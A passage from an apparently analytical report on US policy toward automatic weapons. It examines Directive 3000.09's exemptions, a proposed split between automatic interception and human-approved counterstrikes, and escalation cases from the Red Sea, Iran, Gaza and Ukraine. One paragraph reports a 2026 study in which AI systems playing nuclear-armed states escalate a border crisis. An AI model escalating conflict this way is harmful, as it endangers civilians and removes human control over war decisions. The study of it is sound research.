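An airliner is different because it is not military equipment. Shooting one down by mistake would be an "unintended engagement", which the directive's testing and design rules are meant to make less likely. But the exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, so such a mistake would not by itself show that the weapon should have gone through the senior review.

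### Exemption from review is not permission to fire

The senior review covers developing and fielding a weapon. Neither passing the review nor being exempt from it authorizes any particular shot. A supervised gun that qualifies for the exemption still has to pass tests and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgment. Its commander must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Regional commanders need approval from the senior officials to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. If a base commander had technicians redirect an exempt gun from incoming rockets to their launch sites without that approval, this would probably breach the directive even if every shot was lawful.

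Exempt weapons get no senior review, so these ordinary checks matter more for them. The Pentagon has been trying to speed up some of the checks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes a September 28 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targeted slow radio-frequency approvals and safety reviews for counter-drone weapons. The memo also called for a single process to cut software security approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing.

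A corrected version followed on November 5. Under it, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's top lawyer through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, which is responsible for getting these weapons into use.

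As Vincent describes them, neither memo changes Directive 3000.09 or deals with strikes on the people who launch drones. Faster approval of interceptors is compatible with the split rule, but an official who must report every delay as a risk has less reason to ask whether a proposed weapon might do more than intercept.

### Autonomous counterstrikes are reviewable, not banned

The Pentagon can still build an automatic counterstrike weapon that does not qualify for an exemption if senior officials approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials have said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

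The criteria for approval are demanding, but they mostly concern whether the weapon works as intended. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The definition does not include escalation. If an automatic howitzer shelled the launcher it was built to shell and harmed nobody else, the engagement would count as intended even if it started a war with the country where the launcher stood.

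The definition of failure has a similar limit. It includes decoys and false signals, so tests should cover an enemy who tries to fool the sensors. But a catalytic provocation can work without fooling the sensors, and a howitzer that fired in response to one would still be working as designed.

The reviewers could still consider escalation. One of them is the under secretary for policy, whose office deals with foreign governments and war plans, and someone there would probably ask what would happen after the first automatic shell landed abroad. The reviewers could also treat escalation as contrary to a commander's intentions, which the design must respect. But an official could check every item on the directive's list without raising the question.

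### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The senior officials do not have to confirm an exemption. The directive tells the under secretary for acquisition to make sure the Pentagon's purchasing rules require a program to record in writing any decision that its weapon is exempt. The program should do this before formal development and again before fielding. The armed services can ask the working group for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review, but they don't have to.

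This record is an improvement on 2012, when the directive did not require one. A program manager now has to state what the weapon is for, and an auditor can check the record. But the directive does not require anyone to publish the record or send it to the senior reviewers. If a program relied on the literal reading of the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, the public and the reviewers might never find out.

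A weapon that needs review can still avoid it through a waiver, which any of the reviewing officials may request from the deputy defense secretary in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The 2012 text excluded the legal review from any waiver, and the 2023 text dropped that exclusion. This change probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to legally review autonomous weapons.

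The waiver matters for the split rule because automatic counterfire would look most urgent in a large war, when enemy guns are killing soldiers faster than staffs can process targets. In such a war, one official could waive the senior review and let the Army field a weapon that returns fire by itself. But the directive does not limit waivers to wartime or to use against a particular enemy.

### The revision that was due in September 2026

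The White House memorandum NSPM-11, dated June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. No published revision could be found as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. Until a new version appears, the January 2023 exemptions are the latest public ones.

NSPM-11 does not mention the senior review, defensive weapons or counterstrikes, so it gives few clues about what will happen to them. It calls for an update that ensures the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also be consistent with a broader policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requires systems to be controllable. The memorandum defines controllable as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An automatic counterstrike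 might meet that definition if an operator watches it and can stop the second shell, but the split rule would require human approval before the first shell is fired.

A Defense Department official has described the current policy as stricter than its text. The official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Academic writers use "in the loop" to mean that an operator approves each shot. In that sense the claim is wrong, because the directive allows supervised defenses to fire without that approval. The official may have meant only that a person switches the weapon on and remains responsible for it.

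Critics worry that the revision will loosen the standard. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But the directive still contained that requirement, and in June the White House still treated the directive as a policy that needed updating, so the memo more likely signaled the department's priorities than repealed the requirement.

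Horowitz is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he expects the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology. But reliability would not protect against a catalytic provocation. Horowitz also thinks Congress could help by codifying the human role in decisions about force.

### What Congress has proposed

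A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, but would have to follow a law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, S.4697, would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

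Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The provision seems close to the second half of the split rule, human control over counterstrikes, though that depends on what counts as authority. A commander who switches on an automatic howitzer has exercised some authority over what it does next, and NOTUS found that the bill did not explain what human judgment would involve.

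In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it had passed the committee stage by July. For the bill to become law, both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it, and negotiators often change or drop provisions on the way.

A separate U.S. Senate bill (2026) would have the defense secretary sort autonomous weapons by the level of human judgment each needs. This could produce something like the split rule, with a low level for interceptors and a high one for weapons that strike launchers. But the secretary would set the levels according to risks to the department's own personnel and to civilians. Like the directive, the bill does not list the risk of starting or widening a war, so an automatic strike on a remote launcher in another country might get a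 low level because nobody lives nearby.

Congress could also try to make human judgment more meaningful by requiring that an operator have a minimum time, say five seconds, to consider each target. Such a law would need an exception for time-critical defense such as last-ditch interception, because a fast missile can arrive in less time than that. For counterstrikes, the minimum would be easy to meet but nearly useless, because an officer can read a coordinate in five seconds but can't find out who lives there.

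The wording of the exception would matter more than the number of seconds. If it covered all "time-critical defense", an army could apply it to counterfire against guns that are still shooting. An exception limited to intercepting munitions already in flight would follow the split rule.

### How treaty proposals treat defensive weapons

Countries negotiating over autonomous weapons also have to decide how to treat systems like Phalanx, which many of them own. One approach is to define autonomous weapons narrowly enough to exclude existing defenses. In a 2018 paper, China said one feature of lethal autonomous weapons is that humans cannot stop them once they have started. Neither a Phalanx nor an automatic howitzer would meet this definition if it had an off switch, so a ban based on the definition would still allow automatic counterstrikes.

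Another approach is to cover all weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, then ban some uses and regulate the rest, as the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For others, it suggested limits such as allowing only targets that are military objects by nature, restricting where and for how long a weapon operates, and keeping a person able to intervene in time.

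Automatic interception of rockets could fit within those limits, especially at sea or over open ground. But a rocket launcher is also military by nature, so an automatic strike on an unattended launcher in a desert might be acceptable too, whichever country the desert was in. If soldiers were standing around the launcher, the answer would depend on whether a weapon that selects the launcher also "targets" them. The word "materiel" in the US directive raises the same difficulty. Like the machines-against-machines argument, the Red Cross proposal protects people from automatic fire but would only partly prevent automatic escalation.

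The United States bases its position in the Geneva talks on Directive 3000.09. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment as flexible, but takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon, intervene in its operation and override it. The directive's text requires less, because senior officials can also approve unsupervised weapons.

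The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons scheduled a review conference for November 2026 to consider the expert group's work. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and a new protocol binds only the countries that accept it. A protocol that the United States did not join would not change the Pentagon's exemptions. It might still affect how US forces use their weapons, because an ally that had accepted stricter limits could refuse to let American batteries on its soil fire automatically across its border.

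## Whether interception gives leaders room to hold back

Interception leaves a government free not to strike back, but this freedom matters only if leaders sometimes use it. Since 2023, leaders have held back after some failed attacks and retaliated heavily after others.

The usual explanation for holding back is that a leader whose soldiers are still alive faces less anger and can take days to decide. If that is right, leaders should respond more mildly to attacks that their defenses stop than to similar attacks that get through. Few real attacks are similar enough to test this well.

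### Twelve weeks in the Red Sea

On October 19, 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over ten hours, according to the U.S. Navy. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, had launched them. Martinez (2023) reported in *US Navy destroyer in Red Sea shoots down cruise missiles potentially headed* that the Pentagon thought the weapons might be headed for Israel, so the ship may have been defending another country. The United States did not strike Yemen in response.

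The Houthis began attacking merchant ships on November 19. They had attacked 23 times by January 3, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on Recent Attacks by the Houthis* (2024). On December 26 alone, the destroyer USS Laboon and Navy fighter jets shot down 12 drones and five missiles, as Nieberg (2024) reports in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. Four days later, USS Gravely shot down two ballistic missiles aimed at the container ship Maersk Hangzhou.

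On December 31, four small boats attacked the same container ship and fired on the US helicopters that came to help. The helicopters fired back, sank three of the boats and killed their crews. An official on the White House call said US forces already had the authority to do this and would probably do it again.

President Biden made the decision to strike Yemen itself, and he took much longer over it. He met his advisers on January 1 and asked for more military options, but wanted to issue a final warning first. The United States and 13 other countries issued it on January 3. On January 9 the Houthis sent nearly 20 drones and three missiles towards US ships, and American and British forces shot them all down. Biden met his advisers again as soon as the attack was over and ordered a response at the end of the meeting, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration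 Officials and Senior Military Official* (2024).

The strikes came a little over two days later, early on January 12 Yemen time, 85 days after the Carney's first engagement. They hit radar sites, drone launch sites and missile facilities, according to the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President Pro Tempore* (2024).

The White House used the wait to work on a UN resolution, collect allies and refine the target list. American and British planners discussed special forces raids and tougher action at sea as well as strikes on land, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How the US and UK Came to Attack the Houthis*. Waiting also let governments separate defense from retaliation, so a country could help shoot down missiles without committing itself to bombing Yemen. Twenty-two countries belonged to the naval coalition that defended shipping, but only two carried out the strikes,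 and a US military official insisted that the strikes had nothing to do with the coalition.

It is less clear that interception explains the wait. Biden held back even though at least three merchant ships had been hit by January, then ordered the strikes after the January 9 attack, in which nothing got through. Defense Priorities' *US bombing of Houthis is the latest example of how Congress gets* (2024) argues that the strikes became inevitable once the Houthis ignored the warning. Biden had other reasons to wait. European and Middle Eastern allies were warning that too strong a response could draw the West into a war with Iran, and US officials did not want to restart Yemen's civil war.

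Interception probably helped keep American deaths in these attacks at zero, and US responses to militia attacks in Iraq and Syria during the same months suggest how much that mattered. Militias attacked US forces there 152 times between October 18 and January 16, according to a tracker cited by Common Dreams. Most of these attacks did little harm, and the United States answered only a few with airstrikes. On December 25 a drone critically wounded an American soldier in northern Iraq, and Biden ordered airstrikes the same day. On January 28 another drone killed three soldiers at a base in Jordan, and five days later US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

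This comparison is better evidence than the Red Sea sequence alone, because the president and the regional crisis were the same, and all the attackers had Iranian backing. But the January drone came after more than 150 other attacks, and some of the response may have been to those attacks.

Biden also had time in those twelve weeks to ask Congress for approval, but he did not. Some members questioned whether he had the authority to act alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strikes on Houthi Targets in Yemen Raise War Powers Issues* (2024).

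The strikes didn't end the attacks. On January 26 the Houthis fired a missile at the Carney, which shot it down, according to Fortune's *Houthis attack American warship escalating Middle East crisis* (2024). By February 3 the United States and its partners had carried out two more rounds of strikes, the White House told Congress. Houthi attacks had dropped during the Gaza truce in late November 2023, before the United States had struck Yemen. Neither American restraint nor retaliation seems to have been the main influence on how often the Houthis fired.

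### Iran's missiles and the responses to them

Three attacks by Iran look at first like strong support for the claim.

| Attack | Result | Who decided on the response | Delay | What they struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13–14, 2024: over 300 drones and missiles at Israel | Nearly all stopped or failed; one child badly hurt | Israel's war cabinet | 5 days | An air defense site near Isfahan |
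| October 1, 2024: 180 to 200 ballistic missiles at Israel | Dozens landed, many on an air base; one person killed | Israel's security cabinet | 25 days | Air defenses and missile factories |
| June 23, 2025: missiles at Al Udeid, a US base in Qatar | Nearly all stopped; no casualties | President Trump | None | Nothing |

Israel struck more when more missiles got through. After the April attack, Biden reportedly urged Prime Minister Netanyahu to treat the successful defense as a win. Israel's response was small enough for Iran to play down, and that round of fighting ended.

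But the October attack differed from the April one in more than its results. It was Iran's second direct attack in six months, and a government that lets one attack pass may feel it can't let another pass. Israel had also just killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and so had less to fear from a wider war. Even in October, the Israeli cabinet left Iran's nuclear and oil sites alone, as Washington had asked.

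Israel may also have waited 25 days partly because stronger defenses would limit the damage from Iran's next response. In mid-October the United States sent Israel a THAAD missile defense battery, which was in place about five days before the Israeli strike. If Israel did wait for this reason, interception delayed the counterstrike but also made it less risky.

The attack on Al Udeid followed US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The missiles caused no casualties, and a ceasefire between Iran and Israel took effect the next day, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran* (2026). Iran had warned the United States in advance, and Trump publicly thanked it for doing so. An attacker that gives notice is probably trying not to kill anyone, so Trump might have held back even if more missiles had landed on the emptied base.

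The wars of 2025 and 2026 also show that interception doesn't stop leaders from starting wars. Israel started the first, and the United States and Israel started the second on February 28, 2026, so neither began as retaliation for a missile that a defender had just stopped. Good missile defenses may even have made starting them seem an acceptable risk.

Leaders can evidently stop fighting even when their defenses let some weapons through. A ceasefire came on April 8, 2026. In the week before it, Iranian weapons hit a power and desalination plant and a refinery in Kuwait, and a data center in Bahrain, according to ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026).

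Leaders can also strike back when nothing has been hit. In September 2026 the US military said it had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in response to attempted missile attacks on a Navy warship, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Between United States and Iran* (2026). The council's account doesn't include who approved the response or how long that took. By then the two countries had been trading strikes for months under what Task & Purpose's *Tracking America’s latest conflict* calls a "ceasefire in name only", and at least 21 American service members had died in the war. Leaders seem much less likely to hold back after a failed attack in the middle of a war than after one they still hope to treat as an isolated incident.

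### Gaza before and after Iron Dome

Israel began using Iron Dome in 2011, which allows a rough comparison of its wars in Gaza. The figures are rounded.

| War | Iron Dome | Days | Rockets and mortars fired at Israel | Israeli ground invasion | Palestinians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | No | 22 | 750 | Yes | 1,400 |
| 2012 | Yes | 8 | 1,500 | No | 170 |
| 2014 | Yes | 50 | 4,500 | Yes | 2,200 |
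| 2021 | Yes | 11 | 4,300 | No | 250 |

In 2012 Israel's government called up tens of thousands of reservists for an invasion, then accepted a ceasefire that Egypt had arranged. The Israeli analysts Emily Landau and Azriel Bermant argued after the 2014 war that Iron Dome gives leaders this kind of room for maneuver, because a public that suffers few casualties puts less pressure on them. But Israel bombed Gaza in all four wars, so leaders used this room to decide against an invasion, not against all retaliation.

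The 2014 war fits the argument badly. Rockets and mortars had killed one Israeli in ten days when the government sent in ground troops. Its stated reason was the tunnels that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, had dug under the border. Interception eases the pressure on leaders only from attacks it can stop, and Iron Dome can't stop people coming out of a tunnel.

Yoav Fromer, an Israeli writer, argued the opposite that summer. He admired the technology but thought it distracted Israelis from seeking a political settlement. Amir Peretz, who had backed Iron Dome as defense minister, called it a stopgap and said only diplomacy would bring real quiet. Their worry has looked more serious since October 7, 2023, when Hamas fighters crossed the border and, with allied groups, killed about 1,200 people. For twelve years, Iron Dome had made it easier for Israeli governments to tolerate Hamas in Gaza,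 and Hamas had used that time to arm.

These four wars can't show whether interception gives leaders room to hold back, because Egypt's government, the range of Hamas's rockets and the Israeli election calendar also changed between them. The only war without Iron Dome is also the earliest. The longest war in the table and the two shortest all came after Iron Dome was introduced.

### Experiments on losing a machine or a crew

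Wargames allow cleaner comparisons because the organizer can change one fact and keep the rest of the crisis the same. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, which played US planners advising a senior commander. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The aircraft was an uncrewed Predator for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, and all four people on board the crewed plane died.

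All three teams with crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small sample.

The players' discussions help explain the result. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the other games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The players who had lost a drone still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

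Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They could choose no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of an aircraft with a pilot on board, even when rescuers brought the pilot back alive.

Neither experiment included an attack that a defender stopped. When a ship's crew shoots down a missile, nobody dies, as when a drone is lost. But the attacker tried to kill the crew, and in that respect the case is closer to that of the rescued pilot. The survey therefore suggests that interception reduces the pressure to retaliate by less than the drone games imply. A smaller reduction would also fit Biden's decision after the failed attack of January 9.

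On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. By his own account, he did so about ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that around 150 people might die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump also said that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference", and The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) likewise argues that the absence of a crew kept the incident from growing into a war. Leaders don't always give their real reasons, but whatever Trump's were, he would have had no chance to call off an automatic counterstrike on the missile battery.

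A wargame by RAND, a US research organization, is less reassuring. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future where all of them rely heavily on AI and uncrewed weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the moves. During an exercise near disputed islands, American and Japanese warships set their missile defenses to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Later, China blockaded Japan, sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a large missile attack that American and Japanese defenses only partly stopped. The fleets withdrew, but the American side said it would have considered striking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

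The automatic missile defenses did not provoke anyone in this game, which is mildly encouraging for automatic interception, the first half of the split rule. The escalation came from attacks on machines, which seemed low-stakes to the attacker but added up until the other side killed people. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Because this was a single game with no control group, it can show that such a sequence is plausible but not how likely it is.

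More recently, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, had AI systems play two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. They say the source of AI escalation is still unknown. Because AI systems make the decisions in this game, it is more relevant to handing counterstrike decisions to AI than to whether interception calms human leaders.

### When a shield makes provocation cheaper

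If leaders respond mildly to attacks that kill nobody, an enemy may conclude that such attacks are safe. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame, in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. His later book, as Space Daily reports, describes drone incidents as new rungs on the "escalation ladder". These give leaders milder options, but they also give an attacker more ways to start a confrontation.

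The Houthis may have reasoned this way. According to the Atlantic Council's *Six big questions about US-led strikes against the Houthis, answered*, they believed the United States would take offensive action only if they killed an American. They would have thought themselves safe as long as the Navy kept shooting down their missiles. American restraint had given them some reason for this belief, although it was wrong.

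More frequent attacks can cancel out the protection. If each attack has a chance q of killing someone despite the defenses, the chance of at least one deadly attack in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To use invented values, suppose better interception cuts q from 2% to 1%. If the enemy then attacks 50 times instead of 25, the chance of a deadly attack stays at about 40%. After 152 attacks, the number the militias had reached by mid-January 2024, it would be 78% even at the lower rate. Room to hold back is therefore temporary if the attacks continue. A government has to use the time to stop them, by negotiating or by approving a counterstrike, which the split rule allows.

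### People approved most of these shots

Almost all of this evidence concerns interception in general, not automatic interception. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes how sailors identify incoming weapons and approve firing orders in the combat information center, the room from which a ship's crew fights. The Carney's captain told reporters that his crew had nine to 20 seconds to detect a ballistic missile, decide whether to engage it and make sure nobody was on deck, according to Nieberg. Public sources don't make clear whether a person has to approve each Iron Dome shot.

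Who approved an interception probably doesn't affect the pressure on a president to retaliate, since the missile is gone and the sailors are alive either way. The evidence about restraint therefore applies to automatic fire too, but only for missiles that people would have been too slow to stop. It is also little help in judging the harm from automatic mistakes, because people were usually there to catch some of them.

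One Red Sea engagement comes closer to a test of automation. On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile got within a mile of USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. Earlier interceptions had happened at eight miles or more. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers the last mile in about five seconds. CNN calls the gun automated but doesn't say which mode the crew had chosen. If the gun fired automatically, it may have spared Biden from responding to a hit on a destroyer two days after the deaths in Jordan.

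## Cases between defensive and escalatory fire

USS Gravely's Phalanx gun shot down a missile a mile from the ship, which was clearly an interception. Shelling the truck that launched it would clearly have been a counterstrike. Many other shots are harder to classify. Some stop an attack by hitting something other than a munition, and others hit a munition in a place where the shot itself may alarm somebody.

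Four questions help to sort these cases. Does the shot hit a munition, a launcher or a person? Does it hit in the defender's own territory, in international waters or space, or in enemy territory? Does it hit before the enemy launches, while the munition is in flight, or afterwards? What can the other side tell about the shot's purpose? The last question matters because a government can't tell from a wrecked vehicle on its soil why somebody wrecked it.

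### Aircraft shot down over their own country

On May 13, 2023, Ukraine shot down three Russian helicopters, a Su-34 bomber and a Su-35 fighter over Russia's Bryansk region. Its air force later confirmed using a donated Patriot system, according to The War Zone's *Aircraft Downed Inside Russia By Patriot System*. Air force spokesman Yuri Ihnat said Russia had been dropping guided bombs on northern Ukraine from that area and that the Patriot units destroyed all five aircraft within five minutes, RBC-Ukraine reports.

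A Su-34 can release glide bombs, which have wings but no engine, from tens of kilometers away. The bombs are small and cheap, so a defender does better to destroy the aircraft before it drops them. If a battery fires two missiles at each target, it uses two on an aircraft carrying four bombs, but eight on the bombs once they are released. But to fire before the release, the defender must target a crewed aircraft that is over enemy territory and has not yet attacked on this flight.

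Outsiders could not tell at first who had fired. Three days later, *A black day for Russia’s air force. Day 446 of the war* (2023), published by the Polish research center OSW, still described it as unclear how Russia could have lost so many aircraft in one area. Ihnat had suggested that Russia shot down its own aircraft by mistake. Ukraine did not confirm its role until November.

In peacetime, shooting down a bomber over its own country would be an act of war, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so this shot was unlikely to start one. The political risk came from Ukraine's allies. US and allied officials had repeatedly said that donated weapons were only for use inside Ukraine, and The War Zone pointed out that firing into Russia could endanger future supplies.

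There is no public sign that the battery was in automatic mode. But people draw the zones in which an automatic battery may fire, so where they draw them could determine whether it defends a Ukrainian town or shoots at aircraft over Bryansk. Requiring human approval for such shots would add little delay. One of the helicopters came down about 50 km north of the border, and a bomber flying at 250 meters per second takes more than three minutes to cover that distance.

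### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is easy to see during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines produce a bright plume. After that, it can release decoys along with its warhead. An interceptor fired from a safe position on the ground or at sea can rarely reach the missile before the boost phase ends, so planners want to put interceptors on satellites. Each satellite is within range of a launch site for only a small part of its orbit, so the defender needs a great many satellites.

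The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how many more interceptors a defender would need if a person had time to decide whether to fire. For a solid-fuel missile, the study assumes 30 seconds to detect the launch, another 15 to work out where to aim, and an interception no later than 165 seconds after launch. This leaves the interceptor 120 seconds to fly. If it takes about 41 seconds to reach its full speed of 4 km per second, it covers roughly 400 km in that time. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, it covers only about 280 km. This halves the area it can reach, so the defender needs about twice as many interceptors. In the society's fuller calculation, the number needed against ten missiles launched in rapid succession rises by a factor of 2.25, from about 16,000 to 36,000.

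Liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, so allowing time for a decision adds less to the cost of intercepting them. Allowing 30 seconds raises the number of interceptors needed against ten of these missiles from about 4,000 to 5,500. The society estimates that the larger system would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, so the 30 seconds add roughly $27 billion to $49 billion. Cheaper rockets could reduce these costs a lot, but a government would still save money by firing automatically.

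Automatic fire is harder to justify here than at a base in Iraq. C-RAM tracks rockets whose motors have burned out, but nobody can reliably calculate an ICBM's impact point while its engines are still burning. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the society's study, writes in *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) that a system could probably fire automatically 45 seconds after a solid-fuel launch. But it would usually need at least 30 more seconds to determine whether the rocket was an ICBM on an attack trajectory, so a system that fired as early as possible might be shooting at a satellite launch. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into orbit every year, and no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed ICBM at another. In the earlier model, p is therefore close to zero in peacetime, although S, the harm from losing a city, is enormous.

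An interceptor that breaks up a rocket fired from North Korea may leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then come down in China, Russia or Canada. The society thinks it would probably explode over a thinly populated area. Other countries would also see thousands of interceptors in orbit as weapons that could destroy their satellites, whatever the owner said they were for.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, may include such interceptors. The Pentagon wants an initial version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage will connect existing defenses and focus on attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on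 national leaders. The space interceptors are much earlier in development. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

It is uncertain whether the United States will ever buy space-based interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that does roughly what Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space interceptors accounting for 60% of that. CBO's design uses 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost of the system he plans to build at $185 billion. He told lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors would not go into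 production if the Pentagon couldn't make them affordable, Defense One (2026) reports. The money for 2027 is also in doubt. The Pentagon asked Congress to provide nearly all of it through a special one-time bill, and in November Senate appropriators proposed a smaller sum through the regular budget.

The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design, so it is unclear who would approve a shot. The first large tests focused on command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In CBO's own design, each layer of interceptors could keep operating if it lost contact with national command. That would be useful in an attack that began by killing the country's leaders, but a junior officer or a computer would then have to decide whether to fire.

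### Missiles still on the launch rail

On January 16, 2024, four days after the first American and British strikes on Yemen, US forces destroyed four Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles that US Central Command said were ready to launch. The next day they struck 14 more missiles on their launch rails. The command said these were an imminent threat to merchant ships and US warships and described such attacks as self-defense.

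The military advantage is obvious. A ship that fires two interceptors at each missile would need 28 against 14 missiles in the air, and it might still miss one.

A missile on its launch rail has no flight path, so no computer can work out where it will land. Analysts have to infer its target from its type, its position, the direction it points and what its crew is doing. The missile may be a decoy or part of a drill. In Yemen, the Houthis had been firing at ships for two months, which made the inference fairly safe. A first strike on missiles that another country had rolled out during a tense week would rest on much weaker evidence.

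A country hit by a preemptive strike sees explosions on its own soil before it has fired anything, which could be disastrous between nuclear powers. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for destroying North Korean missiles before launch if an attack appears imminent. Under a law that North Korea adopted in 2022, its nuclear forces are to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. If North Korea followed this law in practice, a carefully considered human decision in Seoul could set off an automatic response in the North.

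US policy already calls some pre-launch strikes missile defense. According to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025), Trump's order includes capabilities to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch and in the boost phase". An army that automated everything its government called missile defense could therefore automate strikes on launchers without admitting that it had abandoned the split between automatic interception and human-controlled counterstrikes.

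### Uncrewed vehicles that shoot back

Russian helicopters spent much of 2024 hunting Ukrainian drone boats in the Black Sea, so Ukraine put anti-aircraft missiles on some of the boats. On December 31, one of these boats shot down a Mi-8 helicopter off Crimea, according to Ukraine's military intelligence service. People control the boats remotely, but a future boat might fire by itself if it lost its radio link.

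Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, worries about the word "defending" in the US exemption for weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon could count as defending a robot operating in enemy territory. In his example, a robot dog carries supplies and has an automatic cannon for its own protection. If it wanders near a group of enemy tanks, it could fight them.

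Unlike a camp, an armed robot can go where its owner sends it, such as into a disputed bay or across a ceasefire line. The owner therefore influences where "defensive" fire will happen, and could even send the robot somewhere hoping that somebody will shoot at it. Scharre's rule that robots should fire only after somebody fires at them doesn't prevent this, and people on the other side would see an armed intruder killing the soldiers who tried to stop it.

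The boat could also carry a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles. This would protect it without attacking the helicopter's crew, but the boat would need enough ammunition to last until it escaped.

### Tanks that know where the rocket came from

Trophy has to track a rocket to hit it, so it can also calculate where the shooter is. It can give the crew this position, and on suitably equipped vehicles a remotely operated gun can turn towards the shooter. In March 2011, near the Gaza border, Trophy calculated that a projectile fired at an Israeli tank would miss. It did not intercept the projectile, but it gave the shooter's position to the crew, who fired back.

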